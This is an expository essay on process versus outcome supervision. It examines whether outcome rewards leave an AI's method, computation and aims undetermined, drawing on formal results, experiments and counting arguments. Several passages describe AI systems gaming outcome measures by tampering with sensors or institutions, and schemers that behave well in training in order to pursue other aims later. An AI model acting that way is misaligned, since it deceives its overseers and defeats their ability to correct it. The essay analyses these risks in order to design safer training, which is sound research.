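# Why a reward for results leaves the method open: a premise of the case for process supervision

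## The argument for supervising steps and the premise it starts from

Process supervision trains an artificial intelligence system using judgments of the individual steps in its work, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final result. The choice matters most for language models, which solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers who favour process supervision usually argue that it is safer, starting from the observation that a final result reveals little about how the system reached it.

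In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. It learns a policy, the rule by which it chooses what to output or do in each situation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated a language model as a policy that takes a problem and the steps written so far and produces the next step. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. A step reward depends on a judgment of a single step, and process supervision is training on step rewards.

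### Four premises

Put together from the writings of its defenders, the argument runs like this:

1. Many policies earn the same outcome reward.
2. Some of those policies use methods that the designers would reject if they understood them.
3. Inductive bias and reachability decide which of the equally rewarded policies training finds, and the designers' intent does not enter.
4. Judging steps narrows the choice in a useful way.

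Hence designers should supervise steps.

Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning procedure to produce some policies rather than others that earn the same reward. Reachability is whether training can arrive at a given policy from its actual starting point, with the outputs it samples. A method that the system never tries cannot earn a reward, however good it is. An endorsed method is one that the designers would approve of if they understood it, and an unendorsed method is one they would not.

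Premise 1 is close to a truism. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so two policies that give the same answers to every training problem earn the same reward, however they reach those answers. The reward therefore underdetermines the policy, meaning that several policies fit it equally well. It is much less obvious how many such policies there are and how much they differ, and theorems can help with both questions.

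Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and we can check it by auditing the work behind correct answers. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that their automatic answer check gave credit to solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. One such solution is enough to make the premise true as stated, but how worrying this is depends on how common such solutions are. Tests of equally rewarded systems under new conditions are also relevant, because they can reveal differences that did not affect the reward.

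The argument depends heavily on premise 3, since a tie would do no harm if training reliably settled on the endorsed method. Uesato and colleagues expected that it might not, because optimising for outcomes may produce strategies that are hard to understand if those are the easiest way to a high rating. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expected something similar of one family of learning algorithms. When several internal estimates of value fit the history of rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the one it finds first, a pattern Byrnes called "finders keepers". These are expectations rather than measurements. Mathematical results on which solutions a learning procedure tends to reach are relevant to the premise, as are experiments that hold the reward fixed and change the starting point.

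Designers' intentions shape their choice of training problems, starting model and reward. Once those are set, each update is calculated from outputs and rewards, and the designers' intentions are not an input.

Premise 4 is comparative. A judge of steps can reject some work that an answer key would pass. It is harder to say whether the remaining policies are better, and whether the gain justifies the extra work of judging steps. Experiments that compare training on steps with training on results bear on this, as does the parity objection that step rewards leave the method open just as outcome rewards do. Byrnes made a version of this objection, arguing that each written step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees.

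### Three senses of "method"

"Method" can mean three things, and a premise about method can be true in one sense and false in another. It can mean the visible steps, which are the text or actions an observer can read; the internal computation, which is whatever the network does between input and output; or the aim, which is what the system is trying to bring about, if anything.

Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model's written steps may not match its computation. The model, trained only on whether its final answers were correct, had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. The written explanation for the second step is nonsense, but the multiplication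 is the right one. The network may have represented the problem properly and garbled the sentence, or it may have multiplied the last two numbers because such problems often end that way. We can't tell which from the text. The example was chosen because it is extremely bad, but Uesato and colleagues caution more generally that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

Aims are even harder to observe. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises an exchange with Soares, an alignment researcher, about training a system to imitate a human researcher, Alice. Alice does not murder strangers for their money. This fits the hypothesis that she is decent, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that she wants to conquer the world and turn it into paperclips, because random murder would be a poor way to pursue that goal. In Soares's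 view, a system that attributed the wrong goal to Alice could keep predicting her actions and never be corrected.

In that example, the aim stays open even though the training data include Alice's steps as well as her results. So premises 1 and 2 can hold for aims while premise 4 barely applies to them. Premise 4 applies much better to visible steps, since a judge reads those directly. Internal computation lies somewhere in between, depending on how far the written text actually produces the answer. The same exchange suggests that this is partly a matter of degree. The less closely training follows what a human does at each point, the more room there is for a human-like product to emerge from "very alien intermediate steps".

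### Cancelling digits

A pupil can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors. The same method correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8, but it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

A little algebra shows when the trick works. Let the numerator have the digits a and b, and the denominator the digits b and c, so that the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c). Striking out b leaves a/c. The two are equal exactly when

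c(9a + b) = 10ab.

For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 13/39, the left side is 108 and the right side is 30. Of the 720 fractions of this form whose digits are nonzero and not all the same, only the four above satisfy the equation.

Suppose a learner trains on those four fractions and earns a reward of 1 for every answer with the right value. A policy that divides top and bottom by their greatest common factor gets all four right. So does a policy that strikes out the shared digit, and so does one that has memorised the four answers and does no arithmetic. Someone who saw only the rewards could not tell which of these policies the learner was using. This illustrates premise 1, and because no teacher would endorse striking out digits, it also illustrates premise 2.

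The policy the learner ends up with depends on where it starts. A learner that has seen a lot of algebra, where striking out a common factor x above and below the line is valid, might try striking out first. A learner with practice in finding common factors might try division. Either method earns full marks at once, and after that the rewards don't push the learner towards the other. The teacher wants it to learn to divide, but that preference doesn't affect the score.

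A judge of steps has more evidence than a judge of results, provided that the learner writes its steps down. One solution divides both numbers by 16 to get 1/4, and the judge accepts it. Another strikes out the 6 that both numbers contain, which also leaves 1/4. Premise 4 is most persuasive in a case like this, because the judge rejects the faulty step on the first fraction, without needing to see 13/39.

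Whether supervising steps settles the method depends on what the learner writes and what the judge looks for. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that expresses incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. If a learner writes only "16/64 = 1/4", the line passes by that standard however the learner got there, because it is true and nothing has to be undone. A learner that strikes out digits internally and then writes that it divided by 16 passes too. The judge therefore determines which written steps earn a reward, but determines the computation only if the steps are detailed and the learner really uses them to reach its answer.

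The example also suggests an alternative to supervising steps, which is to check answers on a broader set of problems. Adding 13/39 to the training problems distinguishes striking out from dividing without any judgement of the steps. Almost any other fraction of the same form would work as well, since the two methods give the same answer for only four in 720. Broader answer checks often take less work than supervising steps, so the argument's conclusion does not follow until someone has compared the two. However, broader checks cannot exclude the memorising policy, which just needs a longer table. They also rely on the designers to think of cases where the methods give different results. This is easy for fractions, but if an unendorsed method could be detected only in some rare or dangerous situation, it may not be possible to include that case in training.

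### Where the argument came from

Writers on the contrast between process and outcomes usually cite *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a blog post from April 2022. In it, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) explained why their organisation, Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, had committed to process-based systems. By this they meant systems built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". They claimed little originality and mainly credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, whose own experiments appeared later that year, for what was new.

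Their model of good practice is ordinary engineering. Engineers had no record of very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also had a practical argument that does not depend on premises 1 to 3. Results are difficult or impossible to collect for a forecast several decades ahead or a policy question, so there may be no outcome to reward.

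Their main example of an outcome-based system is DeepMind's MuZero. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing their rules. MuZero has three networks. One converts observations into an internal state, another predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the last predicts from a state how well things will go and which move to make. Stuhlmüller and Byun pointed out that the second network need not be a model of the world, though it looks like one. Training adjusts all three networks together, so they may just be functions that help to predict rewarding actions when chained.

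Later work describes this underdetermination of the internal computation more exactly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as penalising errors in predicting rewards, moves and values. That is a richer signal than a win or a loss at the end of the game, but no part of it requires the internal states to reproduce observations. In the theory behind such systems, models are "value-equivalent" if they give correct value calculations for chosen sets of policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the class of such models shrinks as the chosen sets grow, and reduces to the true dynamics only in the limit. With small sets, many different models of the world can give the required value calculations.

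Experiments on trained networks support the suspicion fairly well. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that a sequence of predicted states usually drifts away from the states that MuZero assigns to real observations. He et al. trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and found that the learned model became less accurate the more the evaluated policy differed from the one that gathered the training data. These results support the point about names, since a network called a world model can predict the world poorly away from the behaviour it trained on. They support premise 1 less firmly, because some of the inaccuracy is prediction error rather than a tie between equally good models.

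*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, August 2022) narrowed the proposal. The system must produce a plan that looks good to humans, and its reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to them, not on how well the plan works. According to Byrnes, who worked out the mechanics in a long correspondence with Karnofsky, the idea came mainly from Christiano. The system thinks in isolation, with no live internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, the trainers stop, judge how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out, and update the system on that judgment. The update applies only to what the system did since its previous step. No training signal therefore spans a period in which the system acted on the world and received the consequences, so covert interference with the world earns it no reward.

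*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", later formalised the idea. The reward for an action is the sum of an immediate reward and an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system optimises one step at a time, so any foresight it is rewarded for comes from the overseer.

Karnofsky's version requires much less than Ought's. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to limit the amount of computation that nobody can interpret, and to give each component a role that people understand. Byrnes says that under Karnofsky's scheme, the system may brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, and the training still counts as process-based. The scheme withdraws the reward from one family of unendorsed methods, those that work by manipulating the world unnoticed. It isn't meant to select an endorsed computation,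 so it needs only a modest form of premise 4.

The main argument in both versions is that AI systems can game outcome measures. Stuhlmüller and Byun reasoned that designers cannot write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they use proxies that do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. A capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to a high score. Lightman and colleagues similarly argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards the reasoning directly rather than using outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour.

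Gaming and underdetermination are different faults, however. Gaming needs a flawed measure, one that gives a high score to a bad result. The pupil who strikes out digits is not gaming anything, because 1/4 is the right value and the answer key is perfect, but the method is still unsound. Both faults arise because an outcome reward carries no information about how the result came about beyond what the result reveals. When the measure is also flawed, a system that tampers with it may score as high as an honest one, or higher. If it scores higher, the reward favours the wrong policy rather than leaving the choice open.

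Underdetermination is the more general premise because it holds even after the measure of results has been fixed. In an example Karnofsky used to explain legibility, two systems are asked to prototype a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as existing ones. One returns software that is hard to understand and a list of detailed instructions for factory workers, with the assurance that its instructions have worked before. The other explains the engineering well enough for people to work out the rest themselves. If both panels perform as promised, both systems receive the same reward for performance, however accurately the panels are measured.

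## Formal results on how much a final reward leaves open

To see how large a tie like the one between the two solar-panel systems can be, let J(π) be the average outcome reward that a policy π earns on the training problems. The tied set contains every policy that maximises J. Training that maximised J perfectly would produce a policy in this set, but J would not determine which one.

### Counting the ties

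In one example, a system chooses action A or B at each of ten steps, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. The outcome reward is 1 if the finished sequence has an even number of Bs and 0 if the number is odd. Changing the last action always switches the count between even and odd, so exactly half of the sequences, 512, earn the reward. These include the sequence of all As and the sequence of all Bs. A policy that picks randomly among the 512, with any probabilities, also earns the full reward, so infinitely many policies tie if randomness is allowed.

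Now suppose a judge scores every step and accepts only A, so that one sequence passes, the one with ten As. Real judges may have blind spots. If this one cannot tell A from B at three of the steps, it accepts either at those steps, and 2^3 = 8 sequences pass. Applying the final reward as well removes the four with an odd number of Bs and leaves four.

We can make the same comparison in bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one sequence out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and a pass on the final test supplies one of them. The judge with full sight supplies all ten, and the judge with three blind spots supplies seven.

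The even-number rule was chosen to make the tie large. If the ten actions instead set a combination lock that opens for only one sequence, a reward for opening it would leave no tie between sequences. The judge of steps would still help the system find that sequence. A system guessing at random would need 1,024 attempts on average to earn its first final reward, whereas step rewards would guide it from the first action. How much a final reward leaves open therefore depends on how many sequences of actions lead to the rewarded result.

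Methods can also tie because they differ only on inputs that never come up in training. Suppose a task has 20 possible inputs, with three possible answers to each, and training covers 12 of the inputs. There are 3^20 functions from inputs to answers, about 3.5 billion. Perfect performance in training fixes the answers to the 12 inputs and leaves the other eight free, so 3^8 = 6,561 functions fit. Only one of these gives the intended answer to all eight, and 577 get more than half of them right. The earlier example of striking out digits and dividing by a common factor was a tie of this kind.

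Each new input that training covers divides the number of functions that fit by three. More than one function fits until training has covered every input, which is possible for 20 inputs but not for questions in ordinary language. Judging steps does not remove this ambiguity, because the judge also sees only the inputs that come up in training.

A large count of tied policies can overstate how much they differ. In a network with a layer of 64 units, swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output. The units can be ordered in 64! ways, about 10^89, so roughly that many settings of the network produce the same output on every input. These settings all perform the same computation with its parts relabelled, so no designer would endorse one and reject another.

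### Aims that produce the same behaviour

Different aims can also fit the same behaviour equally well, even when an observer sees every action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much can be learned about an agent's aim from various kinds of data. It represents the aim by a reward function, which assigns a number to every move from one state of the world to the next. This function is the agent's own standard of success, which need not match the reward its trainers give it. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted. The reward function is partially identifiable when several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well.

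Such candidates are easy to construct. Suppose a robot's reward function gives it points for delivering parcels. A second reward function could give 0 for every action an optimal delivery robot might take and −1 for every other action. The best possible total is now 0, and a robot earns it by behaving exactly as before. The first function rewards delivered parcels and the second depends only on the robot's movements, but nobody could tell by watching an optimal robot which function it was following.

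Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward functions that tie in this way. Let r₁ and r₂ be two reward functions and γ the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The two have the same optimal actions in every state exactly when there is a function Ψ, giving a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a

E[r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under r₁ and for no others. Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the next states that might follow. Ψ(s) is the total that an agent pursuing r₂ can expect from s onwards. Almost any choice of Ψ yields a reward function that passes this test, and the second robot's is the case where Ψ is zero everywhere.

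Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can have several different reasons for doing the same thing, and that the first paper to set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, in 2000, already acknowledged this ambiguity. The theorem establishes its exact extent. Because the theorem assumes unlimited data, it also shows that more observations of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

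A training signal that depends only on behaviour has the same problem, whether trainers score results or steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines this with premise 3: several goals are consistent with the training rewards, and inductive biases determine which one generalises.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who infers a reward function only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment can use any candidate with the right optimal actions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a similar point using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch equally many flies in a world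 where the dots are usually flies. Evolution could not have selected for one aim over the other, and Belrose and Pope argue that it did not need to, because all that matters is that the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to encounter.

The reassurance therefore depends on the situations staying the same. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal odds, and the task then ends. Doing nothing earns 0. One candidate reward function gives 1 for reaching either state, and another gives 10 for X and −8 for Y. Acting earns an average of 1 under both, so it is better than doing nothing. If the designers move the system to an environment where the action always leads to Y, acting is still better under the first candidate, but doing nothing is better under the second.

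Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For many kinds of data, if the way actions lead to states changes, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the change applies. For any average rewards one chooses there, some candidate that fits the original data perfectly will assign them. This strong form requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the example. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, much as a wider set of fractions distinguished dividing from striking out.

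One result in the same paper offers some formal support for premise 4. It concerns inferring a human judge's reward function from the judge's comparisons of pieces of behaviour. Suppose we assign any number Φ(s) to each state, using the same number for every starting state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a complete run these additions cancel except for a constant, so they don't affect comparisons of complete runs, but they can affect comparisons of fragments. If the judge makes mistakes in a particular way, more often when two fragments are close in value, then unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the judge's reward for every possible move.

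Judging parts of the work thus reveals how the judge values each step, while judging whole runs leaves this partly open. The result depends heavily on the judge making mistakes in exactly that pattern, as Skalse and colleagues warn. It also concerns only what the judge wants, so the aim of the system being judged stays as ambiguous as before.

### When a final verdict constrains the reasoning

A final reward does not always leave the reasoning free. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models that act as judges. The model reads a problem and somebody else's finished solution. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution valid or invalid, and ends with a verdict on whether the final answer is correct. Only the verdict affects the reward, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.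 Fan and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the validity of the steps:

I(Z; Y | X) ≥ H(D | X) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, X).

Z is the written reasoning, Y is the list of true step labels, D is whether the answer is correct, and X is whatever the network has computed from the problem and the solution before it starts to write. All four terms are in bits.

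- I(Z; Y | X) is the information about step validity that the reasoning carries beyond what X already contains.
- H(D | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning. It is 1 if X leaves the outcome at even odds and 0 if X settles it.
- H_b(P_e) is the entropy of the error rate. P_e is the share of verdicts the judge gets wrong, and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 for a judge who is never wrong and 1 for one who flips a coin.
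- H(D | Y, X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that is left for someone who also knows the true step labels.

The proof traces where a judge gets its information about the outcome. If its verdicts are accurate, the judge must have removed most of its initial uncertainty. Since the verdict depends only on X and Z, the information that removed it must have come from the reasoning. This accounts for the first two terms. Some of this information might concern something other than the validity of the steps, but the last term bounds how much.

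Suppose the outcome is uncertain by 0.9 bits before reasoning, the judge errs 10% of the time, and knowing the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The entropy of a 10% error rate is 0.469 bits, so the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.469 − 0.1 = 0.331 bits about step validity. If the initial uncertainty is 0.2 bits instead, the bound is −0.369 bits, which adds no constraint because information is never negative. With so little initial uncertainty, a judge can guess from X alone with an error rate of at most 10%, so it doesn't need the reasoning.

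Even a positive bound guarantees little. The outcome is binary, so neither the first term nor the bound can exceed 1 bit. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that contained only the correct verdict would also satisfy the inequality, because a correct verdict is itself evidence about whether the solution contains a faulty step. The bound therefore does not establish that the judge checks the steps one by one. It is also weak where premise 2 is most worrying. If faulty steps sometimes lead to right answers and sometimes to wrong ones, the step labels are less informative about the outcome, so the last term grows and weakens the bound.

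The experiments are more convincing than the bound. Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 3,200 solutions to mathematics problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The model wrote several responses to each solution, and training made everything in the better-rewarded responses more likely, including the reasoning and the step labels. They then tested the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The score of the "instruct" version rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of the "thinking" version, which writes longer reasoning, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A judge 18 times as large, trained on step labels, scored 78.3.

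The gain came through the written reasoning. When the instruct version had to output its labels directly, training improved its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points. Two human annotators checked 60 of the judgments it made with reasoning. It had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 it had also explained the error correctly.

This limits what defenders of process supervision can conclude from premise 1, since training on outcomes alone produced good judgments of steps. It does not refute the premise, because a model that reasoned just as well and then reversed all its step labels would have earned the same reward. Training did not produce that model, presumably because the starting model already tended to write labels that agreed with its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the weaker starting models, did worse. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench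 score peaked early and then fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a shortcut that predicted wrong answers without properly checking the steps. Gains were also smaller, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points, on tasks where the system uses tools over many turns. Failure there may come from a missing action rather than a visibly invalid step.

The trained model judges solutions rather than writing them, which matters more for the case for process supervision. A judge is given the steps, and checking them is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. A solver writes its own steps and is rewarded for the answer. Fan and colleagues also trained the instruct version as an ordinary solver, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, while its ProcessBench score slipped from 63.8 to 62.8. So rewarding a solver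 for its answers did not teach it to find faulty steps. ProcessBench does not measure whether it wrote fewer of them. Training a judge this way may even help process supervision in practice, because process supervision needs models that can judge steps and this is a cheap way to make them.

### A count is not a probability

Only 577 of the 6,561 functions in the earlier example get most of the untrained inputs right. Belrose and Pope argue against inferring from counts like this that training will probably produce one of the more numerous kind. Their main target is an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue some other aim later. The alignment researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in a report. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal, because very many aims would give a system a reason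 to scheme, while systems that earn high reward without scheming need fairly specific aims.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, which argues that networks should almost never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that merely fits its training data can do anything elsewhere, so there are far more ways to do the second. They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the examples perfectly, a number with about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on new sums, yet the trained network generalised. An inability to represent the bad functions doesn't explain this, because other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better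 than chance on new data.

According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post that restates the objection, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability has no definite value until one specifies how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

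For small neural networks, we can compare some of these processes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights can each take only two values. They estimated how well a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data perfectly would typically do on new images. They compared this with the performance of a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. The table gives their results for one network on images of handwritten digits. The first row is simple arithmetic, since a function drawn at random from all those that fit is equally likely to give any of the ten answers for a new image.

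| Way of choosing a network | Accuracy on new images after 30 training images | After 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for every function that fits | 10% | 10% |
| Equal odds for every setting of the weights that fits | 28.5% | 75.0% |
| Gradient descent | 58.7% | 88.5% |

All three rows use the same training data. Generalisation looks hopeless when we count functions and moderately likely when we count weight settings, but actual training generalises better than either count suggests. The gap between the last two rows generally narrowed as the training set grew, though Pakman and colleagues tested only small networks and at most 600 images.

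Belrose has also worked on replacing the count with a probability. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that a network with randomly drawn starting weights would already behave like a given trained one. For a small language model, it was about one in 10^360,000,000. These probabilities matter relative to each other, and a network deliberately trained to generalise badly had a lower one than its normal counterpart. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close these rough estimates are to the true values.

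Some defenders of counting arguments accept much of this. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several replied that functions should be weighted by simplicity rather than counted equally, since more settings of a network's parameters correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalise, and these commenters believe it still gives most of the weight to aims that nobody intended. But the conclusion then depends on the weighting, which nobody has measured for the aims of advanced systems. A critic in the same discussion asked what counting contributes at all once some possibilities are much more probable than others.

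The objection does not defeat Premise 1, which requires only that different policies can earn the same reward. Belrose and Pope's own example meets that requirement, since there would be nothing to explain about the addition network if only one function fit the 992 examples. When two policies earn the same reward, the reward gives no basis for favoring either, however many similar unendorsed policies there are. The objection does apply to anyone who uses the number of tied policies to predict which kind training will produce. Premise 3 has to supply the probabilities of each outcome from evidence about how networks actually learn.

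## Formal results on which method training finds

A tie is easiest to analyze in a system that chooses among a few options, each with its own adjustable score. An option can be a whole method of solving a problem. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so a higher score means a higher probability. Training then changes the scores in small steps, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This is the simplest policy gradient method, and most algorithms that train language models on outcome rewards are variants of it.

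### Two methods that succeed equally often

Write π(a) for the probability of option a, r(a) for its reward, and r̄ for the average reward the system currently earns. Raising the score of a by a small amount δ raises its probability by δπ(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other option b by δπ(a)π(b). If we multiply each change by that option's reward and add them up, we find that the average reward changes by δπ(a)(r(a) − r̄). The gradient on the score of a is therefore

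π(a) × (r(a) − r̄).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same formula. When two options earn the same reward, the bracketed term is equal for both, but the factor in front of it is larger for the option that is already more common.

Suppose a system solves a problem by an endorsed method with probability 0.2, solves it by an unendorsed method with probability 0.4, and otherwise fails. Either solution earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6.

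| | Endorsed method | Unendorsed method | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reward minus average | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gradient on the score | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Probability once failures are down to 1% | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last row assumes very small steps, for which the difference between e^(−score) for the two successful methods never changes, so we can calculate the later probabilities exactly. Although the endorsed method never fails, it gains only at first, while it does better than average, and then loses more than it gained. Its probability is about 4% by the time failures are down to one in a thousand. Its only disadvantage was that it started out less common. Byrnes made a similar point earlier about estimates of value, in the "finders keepers" remark.

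This result depends on the algorithm as well as the starting point. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each update then multiplies an option's probability by a factor that depends only on how far its reward exceeds the average. Two equally rewarded methods get the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1, and their probabilities are about 0.33 and 0.66 when failures reach 1%. For problems with many steps, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this algorithm approaches the optimal policy that is, in a generalised sense, the most random.

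Trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty, which is the starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Methods that earn equal rewards again keep their starting ratio, so the unendorsed method either keeps its lead or extends it.

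Real training has to estimate these gradients from sampled outputs. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) showed that under GRPO the expected gap between two correct methods widens at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities. Even if they start at equal probabilities, one will come up more often by chance and take the lead. In a small simulation that began with equal probabilities, training collapsed onto one arbitrary method.

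As a remedy, Lochab and colleagues propose penalising uneven probabilities among the correct answers. The penalty increased the variety of correct solutions in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because it treats all correct answers alike, however, it would tend to keep both methods in use rather than favour the endorsed one.

There is some evidence of the same concentration in language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that training on automatically checked answers concentrated probability on fewer correct solutions, even as accuracy held steady or improved. One of their problems, colouring a graph, has six valid solutions, so this evidence is more about different correct answers than about different ways of reaching one answer.

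Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, softmax training always converges on the best-rewarded option, however small its advantage, provided that its starting probability is above zero. But this can take a long time. In one of their examples, three options earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the second-best option's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best option's (0.038 against 0.009). If the first two probabilities are swapped, the best option's score rises fastest from the start and training converges quickly. An endorsed method that is slightly more successful than its rival would therefore win eventually, but training may stop long before then.

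### Methods that rarely come up

A method can also lose because training never tries it. Suppose a model uses a certain method once in a million outputs, and training samples 64 outputs in each of 10,000 updates, or 640,000 in total. The probability that the method never appears is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^640,000 ≈ e^(−0.64) ≈ 0.53.

So there is about a 53% chance that training never samples the method and so never rewards it. A 95% chance of sampling it at least once would take about 3 million samples. The true chance of finding it is probably lower, because this calculation holds the method's probability fixed. Lochab and colleagues point out that a method that isn't sampled loses probability as training reinforces other methods.

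Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an absolute version of this barrier, in which training cannot create a method whose starting probability is zero. The barrier is less strict in practice because, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes, a softmax policy generally gives every reachable output some probability above zero. Training therefore makes methods very rare without removing them, though the difference may not matter much in a training run of limited length.

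Policy gradient methods can fail even with exact gradients. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* considers a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. If the system has less than a one-in-four chance of taking the right action at each state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain. A policy gradient method would then barely change the policy, even though it is far from the best one. Algorithms designed to explore can solve the same problem efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the training method rather than the task.

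These calculations assume that each option has a separate score. A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs and outputs, so rewarding one behaviour also changes others. This could make the network more likely to try a method it hasn't tried before, or to use a method in situations that never came up in training.

### What one starting point teaches about another

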